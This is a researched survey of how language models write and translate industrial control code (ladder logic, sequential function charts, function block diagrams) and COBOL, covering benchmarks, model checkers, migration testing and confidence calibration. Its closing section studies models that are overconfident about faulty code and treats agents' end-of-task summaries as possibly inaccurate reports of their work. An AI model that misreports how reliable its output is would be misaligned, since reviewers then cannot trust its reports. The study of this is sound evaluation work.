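The largest test of ladder generation is *Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which used XG5000 diagrams from a production environment. Kang, Cho and colleagues divided the diagrams into small functional units, and a PLC programmer wrote an instruction for each. They trained models on 13,124 units and tested them on 500 others. A generated program counted as correct only if its graph of elements and connections exactly matched the original's.

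Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The full method, which added a similar example to each request and trained the model to prefer the correct diagram to a slightly damaged copy, raised this to 67.2%. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored 51.8% with retrieved examples but no fine-tuning. These scores are for diagrams written as Python code that builds the graph. The full method scored 65.2% with XML or JSON, so the encoding mattered little after training on thousands of examples.

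Exact matching is strict because it rejects a correct rung arranged differently from the reference. But the researchers split the units at random, and production ladder contains many repeated routines, so some test diagrams may have been nearly identical to training ones. That would make the scores overstate performance on a new kind of machine. Outsiders can't check because the data is confidential.

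In *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026) tested the translation of a single program, a shift register, from Rockwell's ladder format to Siemens'. Their fine-tuned model, which they do not name, correctly translated 396 of 437 elements (90.6%). It did worst on branches, with 35 of 41 correct (85.4%), which the researchers attribute to the Rockwell files often leaving the branch structure implicit. The two start-stop rungs differ by a misplaced branch. Six of the program's 64 rungs were wrong or incomplete, so an engineer would still have to check all 64.

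No published test appears to measure how often a named model released in 2026 writes a correct ladder diagram from a description. For Structured Text, by contrast, CycleBench alone has results for eight models, including GPT-5.5. The closest equivalent for a graphical language is *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, which tested three models from 2025 or earlier (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3) on Structured Text and function block diagrams. The diagrams were more error-prone, partly because the models had to maintain many XML references and connections.

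Manufacturers already sell products that generate ladder diagrams. Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) describes an agent that generates ladder and Siemens' version of Structured Text inside the company's engineering software. After a pilot with more than 100 companies, Siemens advertised tasks done two to five times faster and "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". It does not explain how it measured quality, and it gives no accuracy figure for ladder.

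Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot can also create ladder routines. It can explain safety-related PLC code but not modify it, even though industrial safety standards class ladder as a limited-variability language, one that restricts what a programmer can express. Mitsubishi Electric's *LLM-Based Program Analysis for Ladder Program* (2026) describes a tool that explains existing ladder programs to engineers who need to change them.

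### Sequential function charts

A sequential function chart shows a process as a series of steps, such as filling, heating and draining a tank. A condition called a transition determines when the process moves to the next step. Branches let the process take one of several routes or follow several at once. Old ladder programs often spread such a sequence over many rungs, and a chart would make it easier to follow.

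In *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model*, Zhang and de Sousa (2025) tested whether a model could recover a sequential function chart (SFC) from a ladder diagram (LD). Converting a chart to ladder is easy, so they generated random charts, converted them with ordinary code and asked GPT-4o-mini to reverse the conversion. They fine-tuned the model on 100 pairs, kept 20 for validation and tested it on three further sets of 100. An answer had to pass a compiler's syntax check and have the same structure as the original chart.

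The fine-tuned model succeeded in 79% of cases on the set that mixed both kinds of branch. The original model succeeded in 14% with a few examples in the prompt, and without examples it never produced a chart that compiled. On charts with only parallel branches, the fine-tuned model reached 91%. Common errors included typing mistakes, missing variable declarations and omitted parallel branches, and accuracy fell as the charts grew longer.

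The experiment used text instead of real ladder files. Each rung was a line such as "IF C AND F AND Z", followed by the variables to switch on or off. The charts had no actions, so they didn't control anything, and the dataset left out input and output variables. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to reorganise this kind of logic, but not that it can convert a factory's old ladder program.

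*LLM4SFC* (Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) used 2,390 real sequential function charts from 34 manufacturing projects, with Structured Text inside the steps. The model writes only the steps, their code and the transitions, in a short text format. Ordinary code then converts this to PLCopen XML, and the engineering software fills in the remaining drawing details.

A generated chart counted as a success if its structure was valid and its Structured Text passed a syntax check. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 96.7%, while the best fine-tuned open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, scored 81.9%. These scores allow ten attempts per chart for the commercial models and five for the open ones, so success rates for a single attempt would probably be lower. Blocking any token that would break the text format raised the open models' success rate from about 15% to about 70%.

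Glick and colleagues also report a "safety" score of 99.2% for o3-mini. The score covers faults in the chart itself, such as a jump out of one parallel branch while the others are still running, so a chart that opens the wrong valve could still pass.

A neural network compared each chart with the user's request to judge whether the chart did what was asked. Every model scored between 0.89 and 0.93, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. The requests were probably more complete than an engineer's first description would be, because GPT-4o wrote them by summarising the finished charts.

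### Function block diagrams from plant descriptions

*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at ABB, applies a similar division of labour to function block diagrams. It starts from a control narrative, a document in which designers describe how a plant should operate. For each part of the plant, GPT-5 selects a control strategy and suitable library blocks, then writes the blocks and connections in a compact notation. Ordinary code calculates the layout and produces a diagram that engineers can open and edit.

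In one example, acid may flow into a fertiliser plant's reactor only while the reactor's level is between 20% and 90%. The resulting diagram had 11 function blocks and 32 connections. The full evaluation covered 65 such sections from 10 narratives for different kinds of plant. ABB's customers' documents are confidential, so an LLM generated the narratives from textbooks and plant drawings, and engineers checked the generated text.

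GPT-5 chose the right control strategy in every section. It correctly made 98.6% of the connections for those strategies and set 168 of 173 alarm values. Koziolek and colleagues did not score what they call "glue logic", which includes Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic, because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. A mistake like the one in the second start-stop rung would therefore not have affected the scores. The researchers judged the Boolean expressions for interlocks correct, but noted that GPT-5 left out some safety features that the simplified block library did not support well.

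ABB's claimed time saving of 94% to 96% covers only the construction of a diagram, where about 5 minutes of corrections replace an estimated 86 to 128 minutes of manual work. ABB estimates that checking whether the diagram behaves correctly takes a median of about 43 more minutes, whether a person or GPT-5 built it. Adding that time to both sides reduces the saving to about 63% to 72%. That would still be large, but the researchers estimated the manual times and did not measure them.

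These projects differ in whether they produce a diagram that engineering software can open:

| Work | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | XML, JSON or Python code | A graph for scoring; only the XML resembles the editor's own files |
| Ogundare and colleagues | Siemens XML, corrected by ordinary code | True ladder diagram |
| Zhang and de Sousa | Standard text form of a chart | Textual substitute, from a textual substitute for ladder |
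| Glick and colleagues | Short text format | True sequential function chart |
| Koziolek and colleagues | Compact block notation | True function block diagram |

Having ordinary code draw the diagram should work for ladder too, since a simple rung is a Boolean expression. In June 2026, Siemens introduced XLad, a ladder language that lets users switch between a diagram and readable text. Siemens calls the text "AI-ready". A model writing this text wouldn't have to produce the XML references, but it could still put `NOT Stop` in the wrong place.

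### Checking ladder programs

A model checker can catch that mistake if someone gives it the right property and it reads the diagram correctly. Dantas and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own checker, ESBMC-PLC, accepted graphical ladder files without reading any of the rungs. Every variable stayed false, so a rule such as "the pump runs only if the pool is low" held automatically, and the checker reported that the program was safe. It would have approved almost anything an agent submitted. The team fixed the fault in June 2026 and tested the new version on three graphical programs.

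In September, the same researchers published a larger set of tests for such tools. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents 50 benchmarks with 83 program variants. Each has a formal property and an expected verdict, and 34 of the variants contain a violation. Half the benchmarks are graphical ladder programs, 15 are ladder in text form and 10 are Structured Text. The researchers favoured graphical ladder because engineers exchange real programs in that form and no earlier verification suite covered it.

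Two public collections contained tank controllers in normal and sabotaged versions. The sabotage added an endless loop that stopped the scan from finishing, but it did not change the interlock between the valves. Checking the interlock, the obvious property, would therefore have passed every sabotaged program, so the researchers based the expected verdicts on whether every scan finishes.

ESBMC-PLC ran all 45 variants of the graphical benchmarks. It gave the expected verdict on 43 and reached no verdict on the other two, which nuXmv then proved safe. ESBMC-PLC could not run the remaining 38 variants in their original formats. When the researchers converted the timer and counter programs, some expected verdicts no longer applied, because tools differ on the exact behavior of a standard timer. No model checker has yet confirmed the verdicts for 19 of the 50 benchmarks.

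The suite tests checkers, so it doesn't measure how often an LLM writes correct ladder logic. It can help a team decide which checker to run on a coding agent's output. On this evidence, ESBMC-PLC is a reasonable choice for small interlocks but a poor one for programs with timers. Most of the programs are small and have a single property, and the researchers wrote 31 of the 50 benchmarks themselves. The faults in the two public collections are all endless loops, unlike the misplaced contacts and misread requirements that a model might produce.

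For the start-stop rung, a suitable property would be "if someone is pressing Stop, Run is off at the end of the scan". A checker would reject the second version, with pressing both buttons at once as the counterexample. But the property has to express "pressing Stop" as a value of the Stop input. If the property's author also assumed that the input is true when someone presses Stop, the checker would approve a program that, with a normally closed button, runs the motor only while someone holds Stop down.

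## COBOL: writing, repairing and replacing old business code

A fault in ladder logic usually shows up in how a machine behaves, but a COBOL program with a fault is more likely to finish normally and leave a wrong amount in a record. This risk applies whether a model is writing new COBOL, repairing old code or translating it into another language, usually Java.

### Features that trip models up

A COBOL program has four divisions in a fixed order. The identification division names the program, the environment division describes the system it runs on, the data division declares the variables, and the procedure division holds the instructions. Divisions contain sections, such as the linkage section, through which one program passes data to another. A program can have only one linkage section, but Dau and colleagues show a generated program with two, each declaring different data. The compiler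 reported the error six lines after the second one began, at the start of the procedure division, so the cause was hard to identify from the message.

COBOL also requires a programmer to describe the layout of each data field, using a PIC ("picture") clause:

| Clause | What the field holds |
|---|---|
| `PIC X(20)` | 20 characters of text |
| `PIC 9(5)` | A whole number of up to five digits |
| `PIC 9(5)V99` | Five digits before the decimal point and two after it |
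| `PIC S9(5)V99` | The same, with a plus or minus sign |

The `V` marks where the decimal point belongs but takes up no space. A file therefore holds 10.20 as the digits 0001020, and a program that declares the same field as `PIC 9(4)V999` will read it as 1.020. Fields also have a fixed size, so if a program moves 1,000 into a three-digit field, the field will hold 000.

COBOL's built-in functions have an unusual syntax. To get the remainder after dividing `WS-N` by 2, a programmer writes `FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)`. In one of Dau and colleagues' examples, a model wrote `WS-N MOD 2`, as it might in Pascal or Visual Basic, and the compiler rejected it. Scarce training data leads models to borrow syntax in other rare languages too.

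A misplaced full stop can change what a COBOL program does without preventing it from compiling, because a full stop ends every `IF` statement that is still open. Suppose a program should mark an overdrawn account and then charge it a fee. If a model puts a full stop after the first instruction, the program will charge every account, even though the indentation suggests that the fee applies only to overdrawn ones.

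### A rounding error that produces no message

COBOL's decimal arithmetic is exact, but a result often has more decimal places than the field that will hold it. These lines calculate a fee of 12.5% in two ways:

```cobol
01  BALANCE    PIC 9(5)V99  VALUE 10.20.
01  FEE-RATE   PIC 9V999    VALUE 0.125.
01  FEE        PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE FEE = BALANCE * FEE-RATE
COMPUTE FEE ROUNDED = BALANCE * FEE-RATE
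```

The exact product is 10.20 × 0.125 = 1.275, but `FEE` has room for only two decimal places. By default, COBOL drops the extra digit and stores 1.27, while with `ROUNDED` it stores 1.28. If a million accounts each had this balance, the totals would differ by 10,000.

Either result could be right, depending on the bank's rules. Both statements compile and run, so an agent that chose the wrong one would get no error message. A test would reveal the mistake only if it used numbers for which the two results differ. A balance of 8.00 would not reveal it, because the fee is exactly 1.00 with or without `ROUNDED`.

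A translation into Java can introduce the same error. Java's common `double` type stores 10.20 as a binary number slightly below 10.20, so the product is slightly below 1.275 and rounds to 1.27 at two decimal places, where COBOL's `ROUNDED` gives 1.28. Java's `BigDecimal` type avoids this problem, but the translator must still choose the rounding rule that the original program used.

### Compiler feedback and extra training for older models

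The first public test of models on COBOL was COBOLEval, which the company Bloop announced in *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*. It has 146 problems from HumanEval, with about six tests for each. A typical problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The benchmark shows whether a model can write COBOL, but very little about whether it can handle files, customer records or money.

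In April 2026, Dau and colleagues published results for COBOLAssist, their loop that returns compiler errors to the model. The models they tested were already old by then, and GPT-4o was the strongest. They also classified 980 compilation errors from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and mAInframer-34B, a model Bloop trained on COBOL. Misused program structures, such as the duplicate linkage section, made up 35.1% of the errors, misused built-in functions 17.2%, and blocks without an ending such as `END-IF` 5.6%.

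Dau and colleagues describe the last two kinds of mistake as unique to models because a 1974 study of human programmers did not report them, but programmers could not have made either mistake then. COBOL gained `END-IF` in its 1985 standard and built-in functions a few years later.

The table shows results for first answers and after up to three rounds of compiler feedback. All figures are percentages.

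| Model | Compiled at first | Compiled with feedback | Pass@1 at first | Pass@1 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.72 | 21.38 | 3.62 | 7.13 |
| GPT-4 | 31.91 | 55.17 | 9.10 | 22.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.50 | 64.38 | 8.22 | 15.07 |
| GPT-4o | 41.80 | 95.89 | 16.40 | 29.45 |
| mAInframer-34B, repaired by GPT-4o | 74.66 | 97.94 | 10.27 | 11.67 |

With three rounds of compiler feedback, the number of GPT-4o's programs that compiled rose from 61 to 140, but the number that passed their tests rose only from 24 to 43. Asking GPT-4o to review its own code without the compiler produced about a third of that improvement in pass@1, raising it to 20.54%. Allowing five rounds of compiler feedback instead of three raised pass@1 only from 29.45% to 30.07%.

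The compiler helped most with wrong data types and undeclared names, because its messages point to the faulty line. The most common remaining errors were structural mistakes, misused functions and missing endings. Nearly all of mAInframer's programs compiled after repair, but their correctness barely improved, apparently because the model had learned COBOL's syntax but not how to solve problems in the language.

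Training on better COBOL data did more. *COBOL-Coder*, by the same team and also from April 2026, describes a model trained on three kinds of material:

- **Public programs.** The researchers collected 40,829 COBOL files from GitHub. GPT-4o repaired those that did not compile, with up to three attempts each, which left 31,492 usable programs.
- **Translations from Java.** GPT-4o translated Java programs into COBOL, and 279,536 of the results compiled. A model then scored how closely each one matched the original. The researchers also had the COBOL translated back into Java and compared the two Java versions. They kept 173,042 pairs.
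- **Textbooks and technical websites.** A model turned 18,498 documents into 153,415 questions and answers.

This training raised the pass@1 of the 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on COBOLEval from 2.74% to 49.33%, and 73.95% of the trained model's programs compiled. About two-thirds of the programs that compiled were therefore correct, compared with less than a third for GPT-4o with compiler feedback. The paper does not test the trained model with COBOLAssist's loop, which might have improved its results further.

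The training data has a weakness that matters for business code, because the researchers filtered the translated programs by similarity and did not test them. The MultiPL-T method, used for other rare languages, does run tests on its translations. Without tests, a translation that truncated an amount where the Java rounded it could easily look similar enough to pass. The model solved only two of the 46 tasks in COBOLCodeBench, a harder set closer to business programming, and no other model in the comparison solved more than one.

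GPT-4o was far better at reading COBOL than at writing it. On 143 short programs, it translated COBOL into Java correctly 85.31% of the time but Java into COBOL only 2.18% of the time. COBOL-Coder scored 83.91% and 34.93% on the same tasks. GPT-4o did better on COBOLEval, scoring 16.40%, when it wrote COBOL from an English description instead of from Java. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap fits the finding in Cangjie that seeing a solution in a familiar language can interfere with a model's writing in a rare one.

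These scores are imprecise and come from older models. GPT-4's pass@1 on the same 146 COBOLEval tasks is 9.10% in one of the team's papers and 15.75% in the other. Three professional COBOL developers preferred COBOL-Coder's answers on most tasks, but the developers came from the researchers' network and compared it only with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Newer agents on larger programs

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tested AI agents on hundreds of tasks in six older languages. All three researchers work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. COBOL tasks make up 46% of the total and cover areas such as payroll, insurance claims and telephone billing. For each task, the agent gets instructions, source files and data. It can compile and run programs, and its work must pass tests that it cannot see.

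One task concerns the daily fees that railway companies pay for using each other's wagons. The agent has to repair four COBOL modules, write a fifth and produce three output files. The files use EBCDIC, the character code of IBM mainframes, and packed decimal, which stores two digits in each byte. If a field is one byte too short, the next program may reject the whole file.

Overall scores for the 12 combinations of model and agent ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%. On the COBOL tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at 34.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1%. COBOL accounted for 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved. Agents did best at fixing bugs in Java 7, where a failing program usually reports what went wrong and where. In one COBOL payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The program ran normally and passed 24 of its 29 tests.

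Tchourakov and colleagues also say that agents' ability to fix and write COBOL is "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 34.8%. Droid ranks first, but with the same model it beat the model developer's own agent by only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Factory's results page, *Legacy Bench* (2026), gives April 2026 as its last update, so it has no scores for the stronger models released since.

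Scores are much higher on a later benchmark, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), in which agents rebuild working programs in another language and hidden tests check the results. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. Vals AI describes itself as an independent evaluator and is backed by the investment firm a16z (*Investing in Vals*).

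Those overall scores are mostly about other languages. Thirty of the 40 source programs are command-line tools in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, and only ten are COBOL systems for translation into Java. The leaderboard has no COBOL column, but its other figures are enough to calculate one:

overall = 0.75 × command-line score + 0.25 × COBOL score

GPT-6 Astra scored 67.5% on the command-line tools, so its COBOL score was about (67.74 − 0.75 × 67.5) ÷ 0.25 = 68.5%.

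| Model | Command-line tools (%) | COBOL to Java, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 36.9 | 69.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.1 | 70.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 17.4 | 70.0 |

Models of very different ability scored almost exactly 70% on COBOL, and none scored noticeably higher. When Vals AI launched the benchmark, it reported 70.0% for both of the leading models on COBOL, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This pattern suggests that the benchmark itself limited the scores. For example, three of the ten programs may have had tests that no translation could pass. If so, the 70% understates what the best models can do, and the COBOL part can't show which of them is best.

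Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised tests and runs the models in different agent software. According to its *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads with 86.88%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 81.01% and GPT-6 Astra with 80.58%. These are again overall scores, and the announcement does not give separate COBOL scores.

Better models explain only part of the gap between Legacy-Bench and Code Migration. Legacy-Bench counts a task as solved only if the agent's work passes verification, while Vals AI gives credit for each hidden test a program passes. The payroll program with the wrong deduction failed in Legacy-Bench, but it would have earned 83% under Vals AI's method for passing 24 of 29 tests. The benchmarks also set different tasks. Translating into Java lets a model write in a language it knows well, which worked well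 even for GPT-4o, whereas many Legacy-Bench tasks require writing or repairing COBOL.

Scores that give partial credit can hide how rarely a translation is completely right, and a bank could not replace a payments program with one that passed 83% of its tests. Among 120 translations of command-line tools, Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced the tested behaviour in six, and no other model did so in any.

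Translation accuracy can also fall as features get more complex. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code translate 12 features of a shopping-centre management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. On average, the translations matched the original on 70% of the rules and database operations checked, with 92% for simple features and 47% for the two most complex ones. Nobody corrected the agent as it worked, and the language was not COBOL, but a similar pattern seems likely in large COBOL systems.

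### Running the old and new versions side by side

Many old COBOL systems have little documentation, so the program itself is often the best available description of what it should do. A team translating a program to Java can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The hard part is finding enough inputs, since the available test data often covers only common situations.

Researchers at American Express have published two methods for generating them. The first comes from Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, published in July. It works as follows:

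1. An ordinary program, with no LLM in it, translates the COBOL into Java. Each COBOL paragraph, which is a named block of instructions, becomes one Java method.
2. Both versions get stand-ins for the files, databases and other programs they would normally use, so they can run on an ordinary computer.
3. Six search algorithms try different inputs and replies from the stand-ins, looking for parts of the COBOL that no test has reached.
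4. When the search gets stuck, an AI agent makes the same change to both versions to force open a blocked path. The system keeps the change only if it reaches new code and the two versions still agree.
5. For every test, the system compares which paragraphs ran, which outside operations took place and in what order, and the final values of the variables.

If the versions disagree, the agent proposes a repair to the translating program, and the tests run again. On an internal program of 4,114 lines, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches (the alternative paths at each decision), and the two versions matched in all 166 tests. This result doesn't show how good the first translation was, because the agent kept making repairs until the versions agreed.

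In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) describe a new method for finding test inputs, which they applied to a 33,429-line COBOL program in October. To reach a particular branch, the method first finds values that trigger it locally, then works backwards through the program to find starting inputs that would produce those values. A test counts only if the COBOL behaves identically when the system reruns it from a fresh start.

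This produced 849 tests, which covered 78.1% of the branches and 95.7% of the paragraphs. The Java matched the COBOL in all of them after the team fixed 61 defects in the Java. The whole set ran in about 12 minutes, so a team could repeat it after every change.

Ferenczi and colleagues then measured what the tests would miss. They made 450 faulty versions of the Java code, 45 for each of ten kinds of error, with one deliberate error in each version. The tests caught 214 (47.6%). The table shows eight of the ten kinds and counts only errors in code that the tests reached.

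| Error | Reached by the tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| Changed comparison | 43 | 22 |
| Position in a table off by one | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong sign in a packed-decimal number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

The tests caught errors that changed which steps the program took, but often missed errors that changed only an amount. Ferenczi and colleagues designed their inputs to reach branches, and any balance that takes the right path does that. In the fee calculation above, a balance of 8.00 runs the same line as a balance of 10.20, but only the second reveals a rounding error. The researchers examined 32 of the missed errors. Catching 26 of them would have required inputs that none of the relevant tests contained, and the other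 six didn't change the program's behaviour.

The comparison also left out some of the data. The system checked that both versions wrote to the same files in the same order, but it did not compare the contents of 36,362 writes or the values passed in 44,993 calls to other software. It also excluded every run that ended in an error, although a translation could easily go wrong there. Finally, the team compiled the COBOL with GnuCOBOL, which may not behave exactly like the compiler on the bank's mainframe.

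A team could close some of these gaps with fairly little work. For each money calculation, it could add test inputs whose exact result ends in half a penny (such as 1.275), negative amounts, and the largest value each field can hold. It could also compare every field of every record written. Ferenczi and colleagues plan to add tests at such boundaries and to compare individual fields.

Even a perfect match would show only that the Java does what the COBOL did. If the old program had charged the wrong fee for 20 years, the new one would have to charge the same fee to match. The tests for AdaCore's drone service had the same limitation. A bank may be right to keep the old behaviour at first, because other systems and customers may depend on it, but someone who knows the rules still has to decide which oddities to keep.

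### How much of modernisation is translation

In February 2026, Anthropic argued publicly that its coding agent could greatly reduce the cost of modernising COBOL, particularly the slow work of finding out what old programs do. IBM replied the same month that translating the code is only a small part of modernisation, because the programs also depend on the mainframe around them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells the agent and IBM sells the mainframes.

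IBM also sells a product that translates COBOL to Java, watsonx Code Assistant for Z. *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation LLMs Augmented with Program Analysis* describes the system inside it, which combines an LLM with conventional analysis of the COBOL. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a separate system that IBM built to judge the product's output. Checking a translation therefore seems to be a substantial job in itself.

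The American Express work supports IBM's point about the systems around the code. In a typical test, the 33,429-line program carried out 244 operations involving files, databases or other software, and stand-ins handled all of them. A real migration would have to replace or reconnect those systems and move the data while keeping the service running. Legacy-Bench also only approximates mainframe features such as batch job control and transaction processing, so a high score would not show that an agent could handle the real ones.

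The same work also gives Anthropic's side some support. Over several weeks, commercial coding agents proposed the test cases and most of the repairs, and working out how to reach a deeply buried branch is a large part of understanding an old program. However, software with fixed rules, rather than the agents, decided whether each test and repair was acceptable, and one of the researchers reviewed changes to the test system.

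Anthropic gives similar advice in its guide to large migrations. It says that before starting, a team needs a reliable way to judge the old and new code by the same standard, or it won't know when the work is finished. The two companies disagree less on this point than their argument suggested. Neither the benchmarks nor the American Express studies measure translation's share of a project's total cost, so they can't show how small that share is.

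The answer also depends on whether the owner wants Java that follows the old program or a new design. American Express turned each COBOL paragraph into one Java method, which makes the two versions easy to compare but keeps the old program's structure. IBM's system designs new Java classes from the COBOL's data and control flow. The result should be easier to maintain but is harder to check, because the two versions no longer match paragraph by paragraph. Ferenczi and colleagues recommend starting with a close translation that matches the original, then redesigning it once people trust the new system.

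## Whether models know and report their weakness in these languages

A wrong amount in a COBOL record produces no error message, and a PLC output can be wrong for a single scan and then recover. Reviewers would find such faults faster if models indicated which of their programs were likely to be wrong. Four possible signals are the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes, the confidence it states when asked about the finished program, the tests it writes for its own code, and the summary a coding agent usually gives when it finishes. Researchers have studied all four, but mostly in Python.

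### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 programs a confidence of 70%, about 70 of them will work. For perfect calibration, this has to hold at every level of confidence p:

P(program is correct | confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from this ideal. Researchers sort the programs into groups by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its programs that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

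ECE = sum over groups of (programs in group ÷ all programs) × |share correct − average confidence|

The Brier score looks at each program separately. The outcome is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Zero is the best result on both measures, but a low ECE can be misleading. If 72% of a model's programs work and it states 72% for every one of them, its ECE is zero, yet a reviewer learns nothing about which programs to check. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, therefore also report a skill score, which compares the model with that constant guess. If r is the share of programs that are correct, the constant guess has a Brier score of r(1 − r), and:

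skill score = 1 − Brier score ÷ (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecaster scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

An average over several languages can hide poor calibration in one of them. In this invented example, a model writes 100 programs in a common language and 100 in a rare one, and states 85% confidence every time.

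| Invented example | Stated confidence | Correct | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common language | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.1275 | 0 |
| Rare language | 85% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.3025 | −0.26 |
| Both together | 85% | 72.5% | 0.125 | 0.2150 | −0.08 |

The pooled error is only half the error in the rare language. With a more realistic mix of 95 common programs to 5 rare ones, the pooled ECE would be 0.0125, and the model would look almost perfectly calibrated.

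### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Spiess and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, on writing Python functions, completing lines in Python projects and repairing Java bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 in most settings, depending on the model, task and type of confidence. Among completed lines whose tokens had an average probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its confidence in those lines as a number hardly helped, with an ECE of 0.42 compared with 0.46 for the average probability.

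Codex was well calibrated when predicting single tokens, which is what it was trained to do. That doesn't establish whether it can judge if a whole program works, because a program can be wrong even if every token in it is likely. In the COBOL fee calculation, for example, a `COMPUTE` statement is ordinary with or without `ROUNDED`, so a model could give either version high probabilities even though only one follows the bank's rules.

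Models can assign almost as high a probability to failing programs as to working ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Python tasks. On the easier HumanEval+ problems, the average token probability was 94.7% to 96.2% for correct programs and 93.5% to 95.6% for incorrect ones, depending on the model. On the harder BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's average was higher for incorrect programs (95.6%) than for correct ones (94.3%). None of the tenth of programs to which CodeLlama assigned the highest probability worked, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-Coder.

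Researchers also measure how well a signal ranks programs by calculating the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failing program a higher risk score than a randomly chosen working one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 signals taken from generated programs, and none scored above 0.70. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports an average of 0.776 across five models, up from 0.696 for the best earlier method. Its method combines uncertainty about individual tokens with two consistency checks, one on the algorithm in outline and one on how the programs behave when run. At that average, it would still rank about 22% of pairs in the wrong order.

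A confidence signal can be more useful if it points to a particular place in the code. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and a small Qwen model write Python functions, and had stronger models repair the failures with as few changes as possible. They trained a detector on the internal state of a small model to predict which lines would need to change. Its skill score was about 0.2, well above the weather service's minimum. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models that repaired bugs, fixed security flaws or responded to review comments. The probability of the least certain token was the best guide to whether a revision was correct. An average over the whole revision obscures that probability because it includes many routine tokens.

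Models are also overconfident about code that has to be secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) collected 36,000 programs from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 Python tasks. It compared several kinds of confidence, including the confidence the models stated, with the results of functional and security tests. The models were worse calibrated on whether their code worked than on whether it was secure. Calibration deteriorated further when the models worked in larger, multi-file projects.

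### Adjusting confidence with past results

If a model is overconfident, a team can adjust its confidence scores using data on whether earlier programs were correct. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw confidence into an estimated chance of being correct. Spiess and colleagues found that it cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.03, but some of that improvement came from scores that don't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. When raw confidence is unrelated to correctness, the fitted curve gives every program the average pass rate. Rathnasuriya and Yang found this with CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where scaling cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061 but left the skill score at about 0.001.

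A confidence adjustment that works for one task can fail on another. Spiess and colleagues fitted one on completed lines and applied it to whole functions, which lowered the average skill score from 0.12 to −1.28. Both tasks were in Python, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between languages, but it is a good reason to retest an adjustment before using it on Ada or COBOL. Scaling sometimes needed more than 64 examples before it began to help, and results kept improving into the hundreds. For a rare language, a team would first have to establish whether each example program was correct.

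Better calibration does not always lead to better decisions. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested seven models that classified C and C++ functions as sound or faulty. Standard adjustments often improved the calibration scores without improving the choice of which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. C and C++ are common in avionics and medical devices, but these models judged existing code rather than writing it.

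### Confidence in common and rare languages

The calibration studies cover few of the languages used in aircraft, plants and banks.

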